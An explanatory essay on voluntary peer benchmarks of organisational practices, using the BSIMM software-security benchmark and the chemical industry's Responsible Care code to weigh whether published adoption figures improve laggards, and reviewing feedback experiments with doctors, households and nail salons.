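# Voluntary peer benchmarking of organisations' practices, and its use for AI developers' safety

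## How a peer benchmark of practices works

A peer benchmark of practices is a scheme that measures what its member organisations do against a common list and reports the results to them so they can compare themselves with each other. The members can be software firms, hospitals or chemical plants. They could also be developers of advanced AI models, with a list of safety practices such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Most of what a scheme publishes is counts of how many members follow each practice.

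Suppose a manager reads that most comparable firms hire outside testers to break into their software, and her firm hires none. Her firm may have fallen behind, or it may find the same faults by other means, or sell a product that few people would bother to attack. She can't tell which from the figure alone. Because the scheme is voluntary, nobody can order the firm to change, so the figure can only have an effect through what she and her colleagues decide after reading it.

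The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is a long-running peer benchmark of software security, which means building software that withstands attack rather than protecting the network it runs on. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *First Data-Based Security Maturity Model Released* (2009), the security companies Cigital and Fortify Software based the first edition on the programmes of two large financial firms and seven technology companies. They named seven of the nine, including Microsoft, Google and Wells Fargo. Cigital is now part of Black Duck, which runs the scheme. The current edition, BSIMM16, came out in January 2026 and covers 111 organisations (Black Duck, *BSIMM16 Report*, 2026). According to Black Duck's announcement of the edition (2026), these organisations have in total about 223,700 developers working on about 91,200 applications.

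### One cycle of the BSIMM

Each cycle starts from the list of activities, which currently has 128 entries, according to Black Duck's *AI Application Security*. The scheme sorts them into twelve groups under four headings: governance, intelligence (collecting knowledge about threats and designs), checks during development, and deployment. The BSIMM's documents call each item an "activity" and each of the twelve groups a "practice". Below, "practice" means a single item, as it does in most other writing on benchmarks.

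*Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 8* (McGraw, Migues and West, 2017) describes how the founders built the model in the autumn of 2008 without starting from a theory of what firms ought to do. They drew up the twelve groups from their own knowledge of the field and interviewed the nine executives in charge of the programmes. From the interviews they picked out the activities that the firms had in common, and they filled in a scorecard for each firm. Every firm then checked the framework and its own scorecard.

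Later additions follow the same principle. Black Duck explains that an activity is on the list because several organisations perform it. This describes how activities are added, but it isn't true of every activity in every edition. In the counts for BSIMM15, the edition before the current one, two activities were performed by none of the 121 firms and two more by one firm each. These activities may have been new to the list, or the firms that performed them may have left the pool. The list has grown slowly, from 110 activities at the start to 113 in 2017 and 121 by 2020, and BSIMM16 is the first edition to leave its structure unchanged.

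Each activity also has a level from one to three, with straightforward activities at level one and the hardest at level three. The team first assigned levels by its own judgement of difficulty, then moved activities to fit the data, so that those on the same level are about equally common. A high level therefore now largely means that few firms do the activity.

The assessors then interview people at the firm, typically the head of the software security group (the internal team that every member has), others in that group, and people on the development side whose work the security rules affect. *Exploring the Shift*, a study that draws on BSIMM records up to April 2020, describes the interviewees this way. It also reports that the interviewers enter in a database which activities the organisation practises, along with basic facts about the company. Assessors gather evidence as well as testimony.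 Some firms return for repeat measurements.

A firm gets a 1 for each activity the assessors observed and a 0 for each one they did not, as McGraw, Chess and colleagues, in *Software [In]security*, set out for the second edition. The assessors give no half marks and do not grade quality. A firm's total is the number of 1s on its scorecard, so any 40 observed activities give a total of 40.

Then the operator pools the scorecards. Each firm enters the pool once, even if the assessors measured several of its business units separately. The operator drops old results, and since the sixth edition the age limit has been 42 months. By 2017 the team had studied 146 firms, but the eighth edition described only 109 of them. The set of firms in the pool therefore changes somewhat from one edition to the next.

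The public sees how many firms carry out each activity. Black Duck's datasheet *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM)* lists all the counts for BSIMM15. Of the 121 firms, 104 used external penetration testers (specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission), 77 gathered and used intelligence about attacks, and 38 gave developers access to security expertise through open collaboration channels. Only eight rewarded staff for progressing through a security curriculum.

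The BSIMM16 announcement gives changes instead of counts. Black Duck reports a 10% rise in the use of attack intelligence and a 29% rise in the use of open collaboration channels, both of which are relative changes in the share of firms. Previously, 77 of 121 firms, or 63.6%, used attack intelligence. A 10% rise brings that share to 70%, or about 78 of the 111 firms in the new pool. The number of firms hardly changed, and the share rose because the pool had ten fewer members. The share using open collaboration channels rose from 31.4% to roughly 40.5%, or about 45 firms.

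Each firm also privately receives a comparison of its scorecard with everyone else's, and a chart of where it is ahead and where it may be behind. It can ask for a comparison with firms in its own industry. The operator keeps individual scorecards confidential, but a firm may show its own to its board or customers.

Anyone can download the report, but Black Duck sells the assessment through its consulting arm. Black Duck's *Get answers to your hardest AppSec questions* also offers a "Maturity Action Plan", a set of next steps for the client. One company thus maintains the list, carries out the measurements and sells advice on the results. The benchmark itself does not give advice. McGraw, Chess and Migues, in *Software [In]security*, warned readers of the early counts that a common activity is not necessarily one that their own organisation should adopt.

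### A worked example

The example below illustrates the terms with ten invented members and three invented practices. A 1 means the member follows the practice.

| Member | Outside testing | Incident plan | Yearly training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
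| H | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| I | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| J | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Members following | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | average 2.2 |

The *adoption rate* of a practice is the share of measured members that follow it. It equals the sum of the practice's column divided by the number of those members. Here the rates are 90%, 80% and 50%. An anonymised scheme would publish only the bottom row.

Member J learns from that row that it lacks two things most of its peers have, and that it is in the half that does more on training. Its total of 1 is 1.2 below the average, which J can work out by adding the rates (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.2). However, J is included in its own comparison group, which makes the gap look slightly smaller. The other nine members average 2.33 (21 divided by 9), and all of them pay for outside testing. This difference matters in a pool of ten but would be negligible in a pool of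 111.

J is the *laggard* in this group, a member that follows clearly fewer of the listed practices than most of its peers. The scheme or its reader decides how many fewer counts as "clearly". A laggard is not necessarily unsafe, since it may do other useful things that the list leaves out.

*Convergence* is a narrowing of the differences between members. It can happen because members with low totals adopt practices or because members with high totals drop them. If J writes an incident plan, the totals run from 2 to 3 instead of from 1 to 3, and the average rises to 2.3. If instead A, B and C give up their yearly training, the totals run from 1 to 2. The range narrows by the same amount, but the average falls to 1.9.

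A reader cannot detect convergence of either kind from published adoption rates alone. If J's one mark, for training, were moved to D, the bottom row of the table would stay the same, but J would follow nothing on the list and D would follow everything. To see the spread, a reader also needs each member's total. The BSIMM reports include a chart of these totals without naming the firms. In BSIMM15, more firms scored between 31 and 40 than in any other band.

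### Where schemes differ

The BSIMM's operator sends assessors, withholds the scores of individual firms, compares each firm with the whole pool or with its industry, and counts practices. Another scheme could make any of these design choices differently.

Some schemes ask members to fill in a questionnaire about themselves, which is cheap enough for a large group to do every year. The BSIMM team distrusted this method early on because of what an InformIT article from the project's first years calls "Soviet revisionist history": people hear of an activity, think it a good idea, half remember having tried it, and end up sincerely believing that they have always done it. The article's remedies were to have an experienced interviewer run the conversation, and to get people to describe everything their security group does before comparing it with the list of activities. Interviews cost more per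 member. Intermediate arrangements also exist, such as a questionnaire with spot checks of the supporting documents.

A scheme also needs a rule for who can see each member's results. An *anonymised benchmark* publishes totals or averages but not which member does what. A *named index* publishes each organisation's score under its name, so customers, journalists and competitors can see which scored lowest. The BSIMM is an anonymised benchmark, although many of its members are publicly known. The 2017 edition names 72 of its 109 firms, including Adobe, but does not show how each one scored.

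Publishing only totals doesn't keep firms' answers anonymous when all of them, or none, follow a practice. The second edition covered thirty firms and named twenty of them, and it reported that all thirty had basic host and network security, so any reader could tell that each of the twenty named firms had it. This happens more often in small groups, and McGraw and colleagues published separate figures for an industry only when the sample included enough of its firms to keep them anonymous.

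The *reference point* is the figure with which a scheme compares a member, such as the average, the median or the best tenth. In the table above, J falls short of the average by 1.2 practices, of the median by 1 and of the best members by 2. The six members with a total of 2 are at the median, slightly below the average and one practice behind the best members, so the same result can seem reassuring or disappointing depending on the reference point. An average or a median can also change between editions. If a firm adds no practices while its peers do, its gap will widen, and if enough strong performers leave the pool, its gap can close without any change in its own practices.

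Finally, a scheme can count practices, such as having an incident plan, or outcomes, such as the number of serious flaws that attackers find in a firm's released software. Practices are within a member's control, and an assessor can check them before anything has gone wrong. Outcomes are closer to what people care about, but they depend partly on luck and on how attractive a target the firm is, and the most serious ones may be too rare to compare from year to year. A count of practices is informative about safety only to the extent that the practices work. When the BSIMM had thirty members, McGraw and colleagues wrote that they still intended to measure how well its activities worked, and called this a hard problem.

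## Four views of what published adoption figures do

Suppose member J, the laggard in the worked example, writes an incident plan before the next edition comes out, raising the adoption rate for incident plans from 80% to 90%. J's managers may have read the old figure and decided to catch up. They may have written the plan because a large customer asked for one, and would have done so without the benchmark. The plan may be a file that nobody at J has opened since the assessor left. Or it may be a working plan, but only because J's managers expected someone to check it and stood to lose something if it failed.

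Each explanation belongs to a general view of what published adoption figures do. In the *improvement view*, the figures lead laggards to catch up. In the *recording view*, they only record the spread of practices that organisations adopt for other reasons. In the *cover view*, they help poor performers look like everyone else. In the *enforcement view*, they improve practices only when someone checks the answers and a bad result has consequences.

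Scholars developed most of these arguments in writing about industry codes of practice, which tell members what to do. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, writes that trade associations' codes are meant to improve members' environmental performance and to demonstrate the improvement to critical audiences. Much of the debate concerns Responsible Care, a code that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989, when public opinion of the industry was falling. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe it as a programme of over 100 management practices. Every member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive.

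This resembles a benchmark that relies on questionnaires, but chemical firms that joined the association committed themselves to its code, while firms that join the BSIMM make no commitment about their practices. Arguments that depend on such a commitment therefore apply less well to a benchmark.

### The improvement view

The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983) set out the theory behind this view in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, where they asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. They distinguish three pressures. *Coercive* pressure comes from political influence and from an organisation's need for legitimacy, meaning acceptance by outsiders as a proper organisation of its kind. *Mimetic* pressure comes from uncertainty, since managers who do not know what will work fall back on a standard response. *Normative* pressure comes with professionalisation, as people with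 the same training take the same ideas of good practice to different employers.

An adoption rate could add to all three. The BSIMM, for example, reports a high figure for external penetration testing. A manager who can't tell whether testing is worth the money may treat the figure as a sign that it is. If she sees software security as her profession, she may also read it as a description of what competent people in her job do. And a director who has seen the firm's scorecard can ask her why the firm is in the minority.

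King and Lenox use the same three headings to explain how Responsible Care might change behaviour without formal penalties. They credit Jennifer Nash and John Ehrenfeld, who study such codes, with the argument that critics overstate the need for penalties. The coercion would be informal. A chief executive is embarrassed when a closed meeting of chief executives hears that their firm lags behind, and according to King and Lenox the association considered such shaming its most effective means of pressure. The association also held thousands of meetings a year, at which leading firms could find lagging ones and negotiate with them.

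The text of the codes sets out the norms. Chemical firms had traditionally taken responsibility for what happened inside the plant fence, and the codes extended this to the whole life of a product. Howard, Nash and Ehrenfeld (1999), in *Industry codes as agents of change*, add that such codes are meant to build a collective identity among members. The codes also provide know-how. Each Responsible Care code lists about 15 practices that a firm can use as a plan for its own programme, and members exchange experience of what works in the association's workshops. Know-how can spread this way without pressure on firms, provided that the practices also benefit the firms that adopt them.

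King and Lenox reason that all of this should affect poor performers most. These firms are the most likely to give the industry a bad name, so their peers will press them hardest. They also hold values furthest from the new norms, and they have the most to gain from other firms' know-how because they have not yet made the basic improvements.

Non-members might improve too. Responsible Care asks members to audit their suppliers' and customers' environmental performance and train them where necessary, and outsiders who have seen what members do may expect the same of other firms. This would make the programme's effect harder to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adoption of a practice rises from 50% to 70% among members and from 50% to 60% among non-members, entirely because of the programme. Comparing the two groups would show an effect of 10 percentage points, although the programme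 had raised members' adoption by 20.

The improvement view claims more than DiMaggio and Powell's theory supports. They set out to explain why organisations become alike, and managers who copy their peers under uncertainty will copy a useless practice as readily as a useful one. King and Lenox use "mimetic" more favourably, to mean the spread of practices that work. A supporter of the improvement view has to show that the common practices are good, and an adoption rate is weak evidence of that if many adopters were copying. Anonymity is a further difficulty, because executives cannot embarrass a laggard in a meeting if they don't know which firm it is. Most of the coercive pressure in an anonymised benchmark therefore has to come from inside the firm.

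### The recording view

In an article on the BSIMM's twelfth edition, Black Duck describes the model as "descriptive, not prescriptive". The model documents what organisations are doing and lets each one decide what suits it. On a strict reading, a rising adoption rate is therefore evidence about the firms and their market, not about the benchmark.

Many other forces make organisations adopt positions, policies and procedures. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), a founding paper of the same school of sociology, lists among them public opinion, the views of important constituents, what people learn in their education, the law, and the courts' definitions of negligence. Professions also spread practices. Once psychologists had a theory of how to select staff and had begun to certify specialists in it, personnel departments appeared in all sorts of organisations.

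The same forces operate in software security. In the BSIMM's twelfth edition, 89% of participants had identified their obligations for personal data, which privacy law gives firms a reason to do even without a benchmark. Jacob Ewers, a co-author of that edition, told Black Duck that nearly all of the most common activities involve a move to automation, so better tools may have made them cheaper. Staff who change jobs also take their habits with them. According to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, DiMaggio and Powell's paper encouraged research on how staff moves change an industry.

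The BSIMM's rule for adding activities also supports the recording view, since firms that performed an activity before the BSIMM listed it cannot have got the idea from the published figure, though later adopters could have.

Black Duck itself does not keep to the strict reading. The same article presents the model as a roadmap to better security, and Ewers says that a firm which does not perform the most common activities should investigate why. A company that sells assessments has reason to present its benchmark both as a neutral record and as a useful guide. The two descriptions are compatible, because people can act on a figure that was compiled only as a record, so the purpose of compiling it does not settle what effect it has.

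On this view, a firm that lags behind adopts a practice when a customer, a law, a new employee or a cheaper tool gives it reason to. Similar firms outside the scheme adopt it at about the same time. Most firms that join already take the subject seriously and want to measure their progress. Their reports should be fairly accurate, since a firm with nothing to gain from a high score has little reason to inflate it.

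### The cover view

Some firms may want the reputation that comes with membership more than they want the practices. King and Lenox explain how a common standard could serve these firms. Without one, firms would respond to outside pressure in slightly different ways, and a customer or campaigner could learn something about each firm from its response. When the firms all join the same programme, they look alike and outsiders lose that information, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Membership also works as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a member can cite its participation as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent.

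Economists use two terms from insurance for the problems that can arise. *Adverse selection* occurs when a scheme attracts the least desirable members. If the association cannot keep poor performers out, they may join to disguise their performance. *Moral hazard* occurs when protection from the consequences makes a member less careful. If the association cannot observe what members do and enforce the standard, a firm may adopt its outward form and avoid the real work. King and Lenox add that a firm that joined to escape outside pressure may make less effort than before once the pressure has eased, so members could improve more slowly than comparable non-members.

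Adverse selection is about what firms are like before they join, and moral hazard is about how they behave afterwards. If members look worse than non-members in a single year, either could be the reason. A researcher has to follow the same firms over time to tell which.

Meyer and Rowan explain how a firm can end up with practices that exist only on paper, without anyone intending to deceive. They distinguish an organisation's formal structure, meaning its departments, policies and programmes, from its day-to-day work. Organisations adopt parts of the formal structure because they would look negligent without them. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which protects an organisation from charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. Another is the economic forecast, which reassures investors even if nobody in the organisation reads, understands or believes it.

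The official procedure often fits the work badly. Managers then let the work diverge from the procedure, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*. They leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid close inspection. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees tend to cooperate, because accepting a credential is easier than investigating. Organisations in the same industry therefore end up with similar formal structures but quite diverse practices. Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud. The staff may be committed to making things work informally, and the arrangement may even get the best effort out of them.

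The pressures that the improvement view relies on can thus also lead to *symbolic adoption*, which means having a practice on paper without the work that would make it effective. A manager who feels that her firm ought to resemble its peers can satisfy that pressure by producing a document. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, notes that researchers have paid little attention to how growing similarity among organisations relates to decoupling, the gap between formal policy and actual practice.

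Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where outsiders find an organisation's output hard to judge. They contrast schools with manufacturers whose products a customer can inspect. Security and safety are more like schooling in this respect, since a firm that has had no serious incident may have been careful or just lucky.

An anonymised benchmark could easily provide cover for firms that do little. A reader who finds a firm among the BSIMM's named members cannot tell whether it performs ten activities or a hundred. The scheme's assessors make it harder for a firm to claim an activity that does not exist, but a thin version of one can still earn a 1. King and Lenox themselves point out, however, that the smoke screen lasts only while outsiders find it very difficult to evaluate members. A customer who asks to see the scorecard has largely overcome that difficulty. Someone who knows that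 BSIMM members promise nothing also has little reason to be impressed by membership.

### The enforcement view

Neil Gunningham, who studied Responsible Care in *Policing pollution*, was concerned with the firms that are willing to comply. They may not stay willing if others can *free ride*, which means benefiting from a joint effort without contributing to it. A careful chemical company gains less from its care if one accident at a careless competitor can ruin the whole industry's reputation. Gunningham's answer is "mutual coercion, mutually agreed on". The majority accept a code voluntarily on the understanding that it will also bind the minority who would otherwise free ride, and the penalties are meant to protect this voluntary cooperation.

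Delmas and Keller (2005) observe that most voluntary programmes have no explicit sanctions against free riders. They also cite the economist Mancur Olson's point that a firm that benefits enough from a public good will help to provide it whatever other firms do. King and Lenox give the example of Du Pont, which had so large a stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it would gain from joining Responsible Care in any case. The enforcement view is therefore consistent with some firms improving without enforcement, because its claim is about laggards.

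In *Hostages of Each Other*, a study of American nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Joseph Rees describes the industry's self-regulation as "communitarian" and gives a chapter to "industrial morality", the shared sense of what a responsible operator does. *Industry Self-Regulation* (1997), by Gunningham and Rees, covers industrial morality alongside external pressure and the roles of the state and third parties. Neither man thinks that firms' behaviour depends on penalties alone, and King and Lenox cite both for the claim that new norms can change what firms want. Rees and Gunningham differ from the improvement view on whether norms are enough without anything to back them up. In nuclear power the norms do have backing, because the operators' own institute can pass its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator.

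Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports that Andrew King, who co-wrote the Responsible Care study, later listed four conditions for self-regulation to work: credible sanctions, sophisticated stakeholders, transparency of information and third-party verification. These conditions depend on one another. A sanction is unfair if it is based on an unreliable report, and a published report is useless to readers who cannot interpret it. An anonymised benchmark with assessors provides some verification, but it lacks sanctions and keeps outsiders from seeing who does what.

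Penalties are hard to arrange in a voluntary scheme. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on each other. A member can also leave, which can distort the published figures. In the worked example, if J leaves because it expects a penalty, eight of the nine remaining members have an incident plan. The adoption rate rises from 80% to 89%, close to the 90% it would have reached if J had written a plan, even though no firm has changed its practices.

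### Predictions and disputed questions

| View | Laggards after they see the figures | Members compared with similar non-members | Who joins | How far reports match reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | They adopt missing practices, and catch up with leaders | Members improve more, unless the benefits spread to non-members | Firms with much to learn or a reputation to protect | Closely, because firms adopt practices they value |
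| Recording | They adopt practices when customers, law, staff or tools give them reason to | Both improve at about the same rate | Firms that already invest in the practices | Closely, if the measurement is sound |
| Cover | They adopt what outsiders can see, and outcomes hardly change | Members improve no more, and perhaps less | Poor performers that want protection | Badly, above all for practices that are hard to check |
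| Enforcement | They improve only if someone checks and a bad result has consequences | Members improve more only in schemes with both | Poor performers too, unless checks and penalties deter them | Closely only where someone independent checks |

The "who joins" column does not separate the improvement view from the cover view, because under both we would expect poor performers among the members. King and Lenox give both reasons, that such firms have the most to learn and that they most need protection. We can tell the two views apart only by looking at what these firms do after they join. More than one view can also be right about the same scheme, for example if some laggards learn from the figures while others use them as cover.

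The disagreements come down to five questions.

1. *Do organisations improve when they learn that they lag behind their peers?* The improvement view depends on this. Laggards have more room to improve than leaders and might catch up anyway, so the best test compares laggards that received a comparison with similar laggards that did not.
2. *Would members have improved without the benchmark?* This separates the improvement view from the recording view. It requires evidence on similar firms outside the scheme, or on members before they joined.
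3. *Who takes part and who stays out?* If strong firms are likelier to join, the published adoption rates overstate how common a practice is in the industry. If weak firms are likelier to join, the cover view becomes more plausible, though so does the idea that they came to learn.
4. *How far do reported practices differ from real ones?* A wide gap would favour the cover view over both the improvement and the recording view. It would also weaken the evidence on the other questions wherever researchers measured improvement by members' own reports.
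5. *Do laggards move without names or penalties?* Supporters of the improvement view say that they can, and supporters of the enforcement view say that they mostly will not. An anonymised benchmark usually has neither, so its case for changing laggards depends heavily on the answer.

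## Do organisations improve when told they lag behind their peers?

Researchers have tested feedback on performance in hundreds of randomised trials, most of them with doctors and some very large ones with households. The main experiment on firms described below concerned prices, so the evidence on how feedback affects companies that lack a costly practice is indirect.

### Feedback to health professionals

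In medicine this kind of scheme is called *audit and feedback*. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, describes it as measuring a health professional's performance, comparing it with a standard or target, and reporting the result back. Cochrane's 2012 review, *Audit and feedback* (Ivers and colleagues), covered 140 randomised trials, and a 2025 update under the same main title (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues) covers 292. In 81% of the studies in the update, the feedback went to physicians. The trials mostly tried to change what physicians prescribed or which tests they ordered.

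In 177 of these studies, the reviewers could compare professionals who received feedback with others who did not, on outcomes such as whether a patient got the recommended drug. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. If doctors without feedback followed a recommendation for 60 out of 100 patients, doctors with feedback would follow it for about 63. The middle half of the results ranged from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so about a quarter showed no improvement or a decline.

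The mean improvement was larger, at 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), partly because a few big gains raise a mean but hardly affect a median. The mean also gave more weight to larger studies. The median is probably the better guide to what an ordinary feedback scheme is likely to achieve.

Some of this gain may not come from the feedback. More than half of the groups in the trials also received education, and 15% received reminders. The effects were larger where researchers had added more such extras. The reviewers judged 39% of the studies to have a high risk of bias.

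Feedback had larger effects where performance had been low at the start, as we would expect if people improve when told they lag behind their peers. Low performers' tendency to catch up anyway can't easily explain this, because the reviewers compared professionals who received feedback with professionals who didn't.

Not all of these trials told doctors how their peers were doing. Trials that directly tested feedback with a peer comparison against feedback without one support including it. To find out which peers to use, the reviewers looked across all the trials for features associated with larger effects. Comparison with top peers or a benchmark was one such feature, while comparison with the average of all peers made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence than a direct test because the trials that used top peers may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the reviewers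 ask for more research to confirm it.

Feedback worked better when it described an individual's own practice than when it described a team's, while a BSIMM scorecard describes a whole firm. Effects were also larger when the feedback came with discussion, practical help and a plan of action. A firm that buys the BSIMM operator's action plan gets something similar, but a firm that only downloads the public report does not. According to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, most research on audit and feedback does not explain why it works better at some times than at others.

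### Benchmarks that someone has reached

A comparison with top peers needs a rule for deciding who is at the top. Kiefe, Weissman and colleagues, in *Identifying achievable benchmarks of care*, pointed out that health care benchmarks usually came from subjective judgement, so they might not describe a level that anyone could achieve. They developed a method for calculating a benchmark from data. It ranks physicians by performance and selects them from the top down until they account for at least a tenth of all patients. The benchmark is the share of the selected physicians' patients who received the recommended care.

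Suppose a group of physicians has 200 patients. The top physician has two, and both got the right test. The next has 18, of whom 15 got it. Together they have 20 patients, a tenth of the total, and 17 of those got the test, so the benchmark is 85%. Using the top physician alone would have set the benchmark at 100%, based on only two patients.

Kiefe's group then tested the method in a randomised trial published in 2001. Every physician received feedback as part of a broader improvement programme, and one group also saw the achievable benchmarks. The benchmarks made the feedback significantly more effective. On two of the measures, the odds that a patient received the recommended care were 1.4 times as high with the benchmark as without it. If half of the patients would have received the care under ordinary feedback, about 58% would have received it with the benchmark, although the confidence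 intervals range from 52% to about 64%. The trial tests the effect of a high reference point more directly than the Cochrane review's comparison across trials, but it covered only one programme.

### Household energy reports

Research on electricity use shows more clearly what happens when people learn that they are already doing better than their peers. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and left notices on their doors. Each notice gave the household's recent daily use, the neighbourhood average and tips for saving energy. For a randomly chosen half of the households, they also drew a face on the notice, a happy one if the household used less than average and a sad one if it used more. The table shows average daily use in kilowatt-hours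 before the first notice and over the week after it.

| Household at the start | Notice | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Average and face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Average and face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

Heavy users cut back under both versions of the notice. Light users who saw only the average used more, while those who also got a happy face showed no significant change. Among households that saw only the average, the increase among the 79 light users almost cancelled out the savings of the 64 heavy users. The average household in this group saved only about 0.05 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with about 0.62 in the group that also got faces.

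However, every household in the study received a notice, so the researchers had to compare each household with its own starting point. This makes the results vulnerable to *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. A family that was away for part of the first fortnight would count as a light user, then use more when it came home, regardless of the notice.

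Regression to the mean should affect households with and without faces equally, so the fairest test compares the two groups. Light users' consumption rose by 0.65 kilowatt-hours more without a face than with one. I calculate from the published test statistics that this difference is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. At the last reading, about three weeks later, the gap had grown to 0.88, or about two standard errors. The worsening among better performers may be real, but this study alone is modest evidence for it.

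A company called Opower applied the idea by mailing reports to utilities' customers. Each report compares a household with 100 neighbours in homes of similar size with the same type of heating. *Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011) estimated from randomised experiments on 600,000 households that the reports cut energy use by an average of 2.0%. Some of these households received no reports, so changes in the weather and regression to the mean could not distort the result in the same way. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, gives a range of 1.4% to 3.3% for the savings at twelve utilities in its summary, *Opower*. Grist (2011) reported an analysis of eleven utility areas that found a similar average of 1.8%.

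As with the doctors, those with the most room to improve responded most. The heaviest tenth of users cut their consumption by 6.3%. The lightest tenth cut theirs by 0.3%, so the reports did not lead them to use more. The EDF analysis of the eleven areas suggested that sending reports only to the households that could save the most energy could more than triple the average effect.

Allcott also checked whether signs of approval had kept light users from increasing their consumption. Opower sorts households into categories by consumption and sends each category a different message, so he could compare households that used almost the same amount of energy but fell on either side of a boundary. The categories made no significant difference to whether relatively light users increased their consumption. This comparison applies only to households near a boundary, and it can't show how the very lightest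 users would respond to seeing the average without a sign of approval. Still, Allcott had far more households and a proper control group, and his results make a large increase among light users look unlikely in energy reports of this kind.

The effect of each report also faded. In *Social Norms and Energy Conservation*, Allcott's earlier study of 80,000 households in Minnesota, households that received quarterly reports saved less energy as the weeks passed, then more again when the next report arrived. Habits did eventually form, though. According to J-PAL, households whose reports stopped after about two years continued to use roughly 2% less energy than the control group. Those that kept getting reports saved 50 to 60% more than those whose reports had stopped.

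### Firms told what their competitors charge

Managers may already know how their firm compares with others, in which case they would learn nothing new from a benchmark. Kim (2020), in *The Value of Competitor Information*, tested this with 3,218 nail salons in and around New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and San Francisco. Canvassers from the review website Yelp made a marketing visit to every salon. They also gave about half of the salons, chosen at random, a postcard comparing the salon's price for a regular manicure with those of its nine nearest competitors, listed by name. Researchers then phoned all the salons every month to ask what they charged.

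Before they saw the postcard, 46% of managers couldn't say who their main competitors were, and 58% couldn't say what those competitors charged. They could have collected the nine prices by phone in less than nine minutes.

In the months after the visits, 17.3% of the salons without a postcard had changed their price. The postcard raised this share by 3 percentage points. Salons that charged more than their nearest competitor tended to cut their prices, and salons that charged less tended to raise them. More salons raised prices than cut them, and the average price went up by 2.3%, or about 30 cents.

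The salons that received postcards also got about 15% more calls, page views and map searches on Yelp. Kim takes this as a sign that the changes helped, especially at salons that had been charging too much for their quality. But Kim notes that some of the extra business probably came from competitors. If so, the gain for the market as a whole would be smaller.

In a follow-up experiment, Kim offered competitor information to salons that had not received it. Managers were more likely to sign up if they were first prompted to think about how much they knew about their competitors. In the version published in 2025, Kim concludes that managers' gaps in knowledge may come from inattention. This is encouraging for benchmarks, because it suggests that managers may use a comparison they would never have looked for. Kim also cites earlier research on large textile manufacturers that had not heard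 of common management practices, such as keeping the factory floor uncluttered.

But the salons moved towards their peers' prices from both above and below. This may do no harm with prices, since a salon can charge too much as well as too little. The same convergence in safety practices could do harm, because a firm that does more than its competitors might take the comparison as a reason to do less. The experiment shows that firms respond to information about their peers, but it provides little evidence about whether they would improve a practice that costs money and earns none.

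A plan in the AEA RCT Registry describes another experiment, with about 240 hotels in China. All of them learn who their key competitors are, but only about 80 also receive figures on how many rooms those competitors have sold. This design separates the effect of the figures from the effect of learning who the competitors are. Like Kim's experiment, though, it deals with a commercial decision that a manager can easily reverse.

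### Why the reference point matters

Suppose three firms follow 20, 40 and 60 of the practices on a list, so the average is 40. Each firm learns the average and closes a quarter of its distance from it. The weakest firm rises to 25 and the strongest falls to 55, but the average is still 40. The same happens in a group of any size if every member closes the same fraction of its distance, because the distances above an average add up to the same total as the distances below it. Telling members the average therefore improves the group only if laggards respond more strongly than leaders. In the San Marcos households that saw no smiling or frowning face, the two responses nearly cancelled out. In Allcott's much larger sample, the heavy users responded and the light users stayed about where they were.

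Now suppose the scheme compares every firm with the strongest one. No firm is above the reference point, so the comparison gives none of them a reason to drop practices. If each closes a quarter of its gap, they end up with 30, 45 and 60 practices, and the average rises to 45.

But the weakest firm's gap is now 40 practices, twice what it was when the reference point was the average. Its managers may decide that they could never catch up and do nothing. The average would still rise, to about 41.7, but only because the middle firm improved, and the weakest firm would be further behind the middle firm than before. The Cochrane finding in favour of top peers doesn't rule this out, since an average gain can include some recipients who gave up. A reference point based on what several real members have achieved, like Kiefe's, should make giving up less likely. A peer ceiling, which is the score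 an organisation would get by adopting the best practice among its peers on every criterion, may be higher than any real member's score.

A benchmark that publishes adoption rates for many practices can encourage a firm to take up some and drop others. A firm without external penetration testers learns from BSIMM15 that most firms use them, which is a reason to catch up. A firm that rewards staff for progress through a security curriculum learns that only seven others do, and may question whether to continue. In a 2018 retrospective on their work, Schultz and colleagues write that messages such as "75% of guests reuse their towels" changed behaviour, and ask whether a figure of 40% would be enough. They cite early evidence that a low but fast-growing percentage can motivate people, while a high but falling one does not. If that holds for managers, telling them that the share of firms with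 open collaboration channels rose from 31% to about 40% between the last two BSIMM editions may persuade more of them than giving the 40% figure alone.

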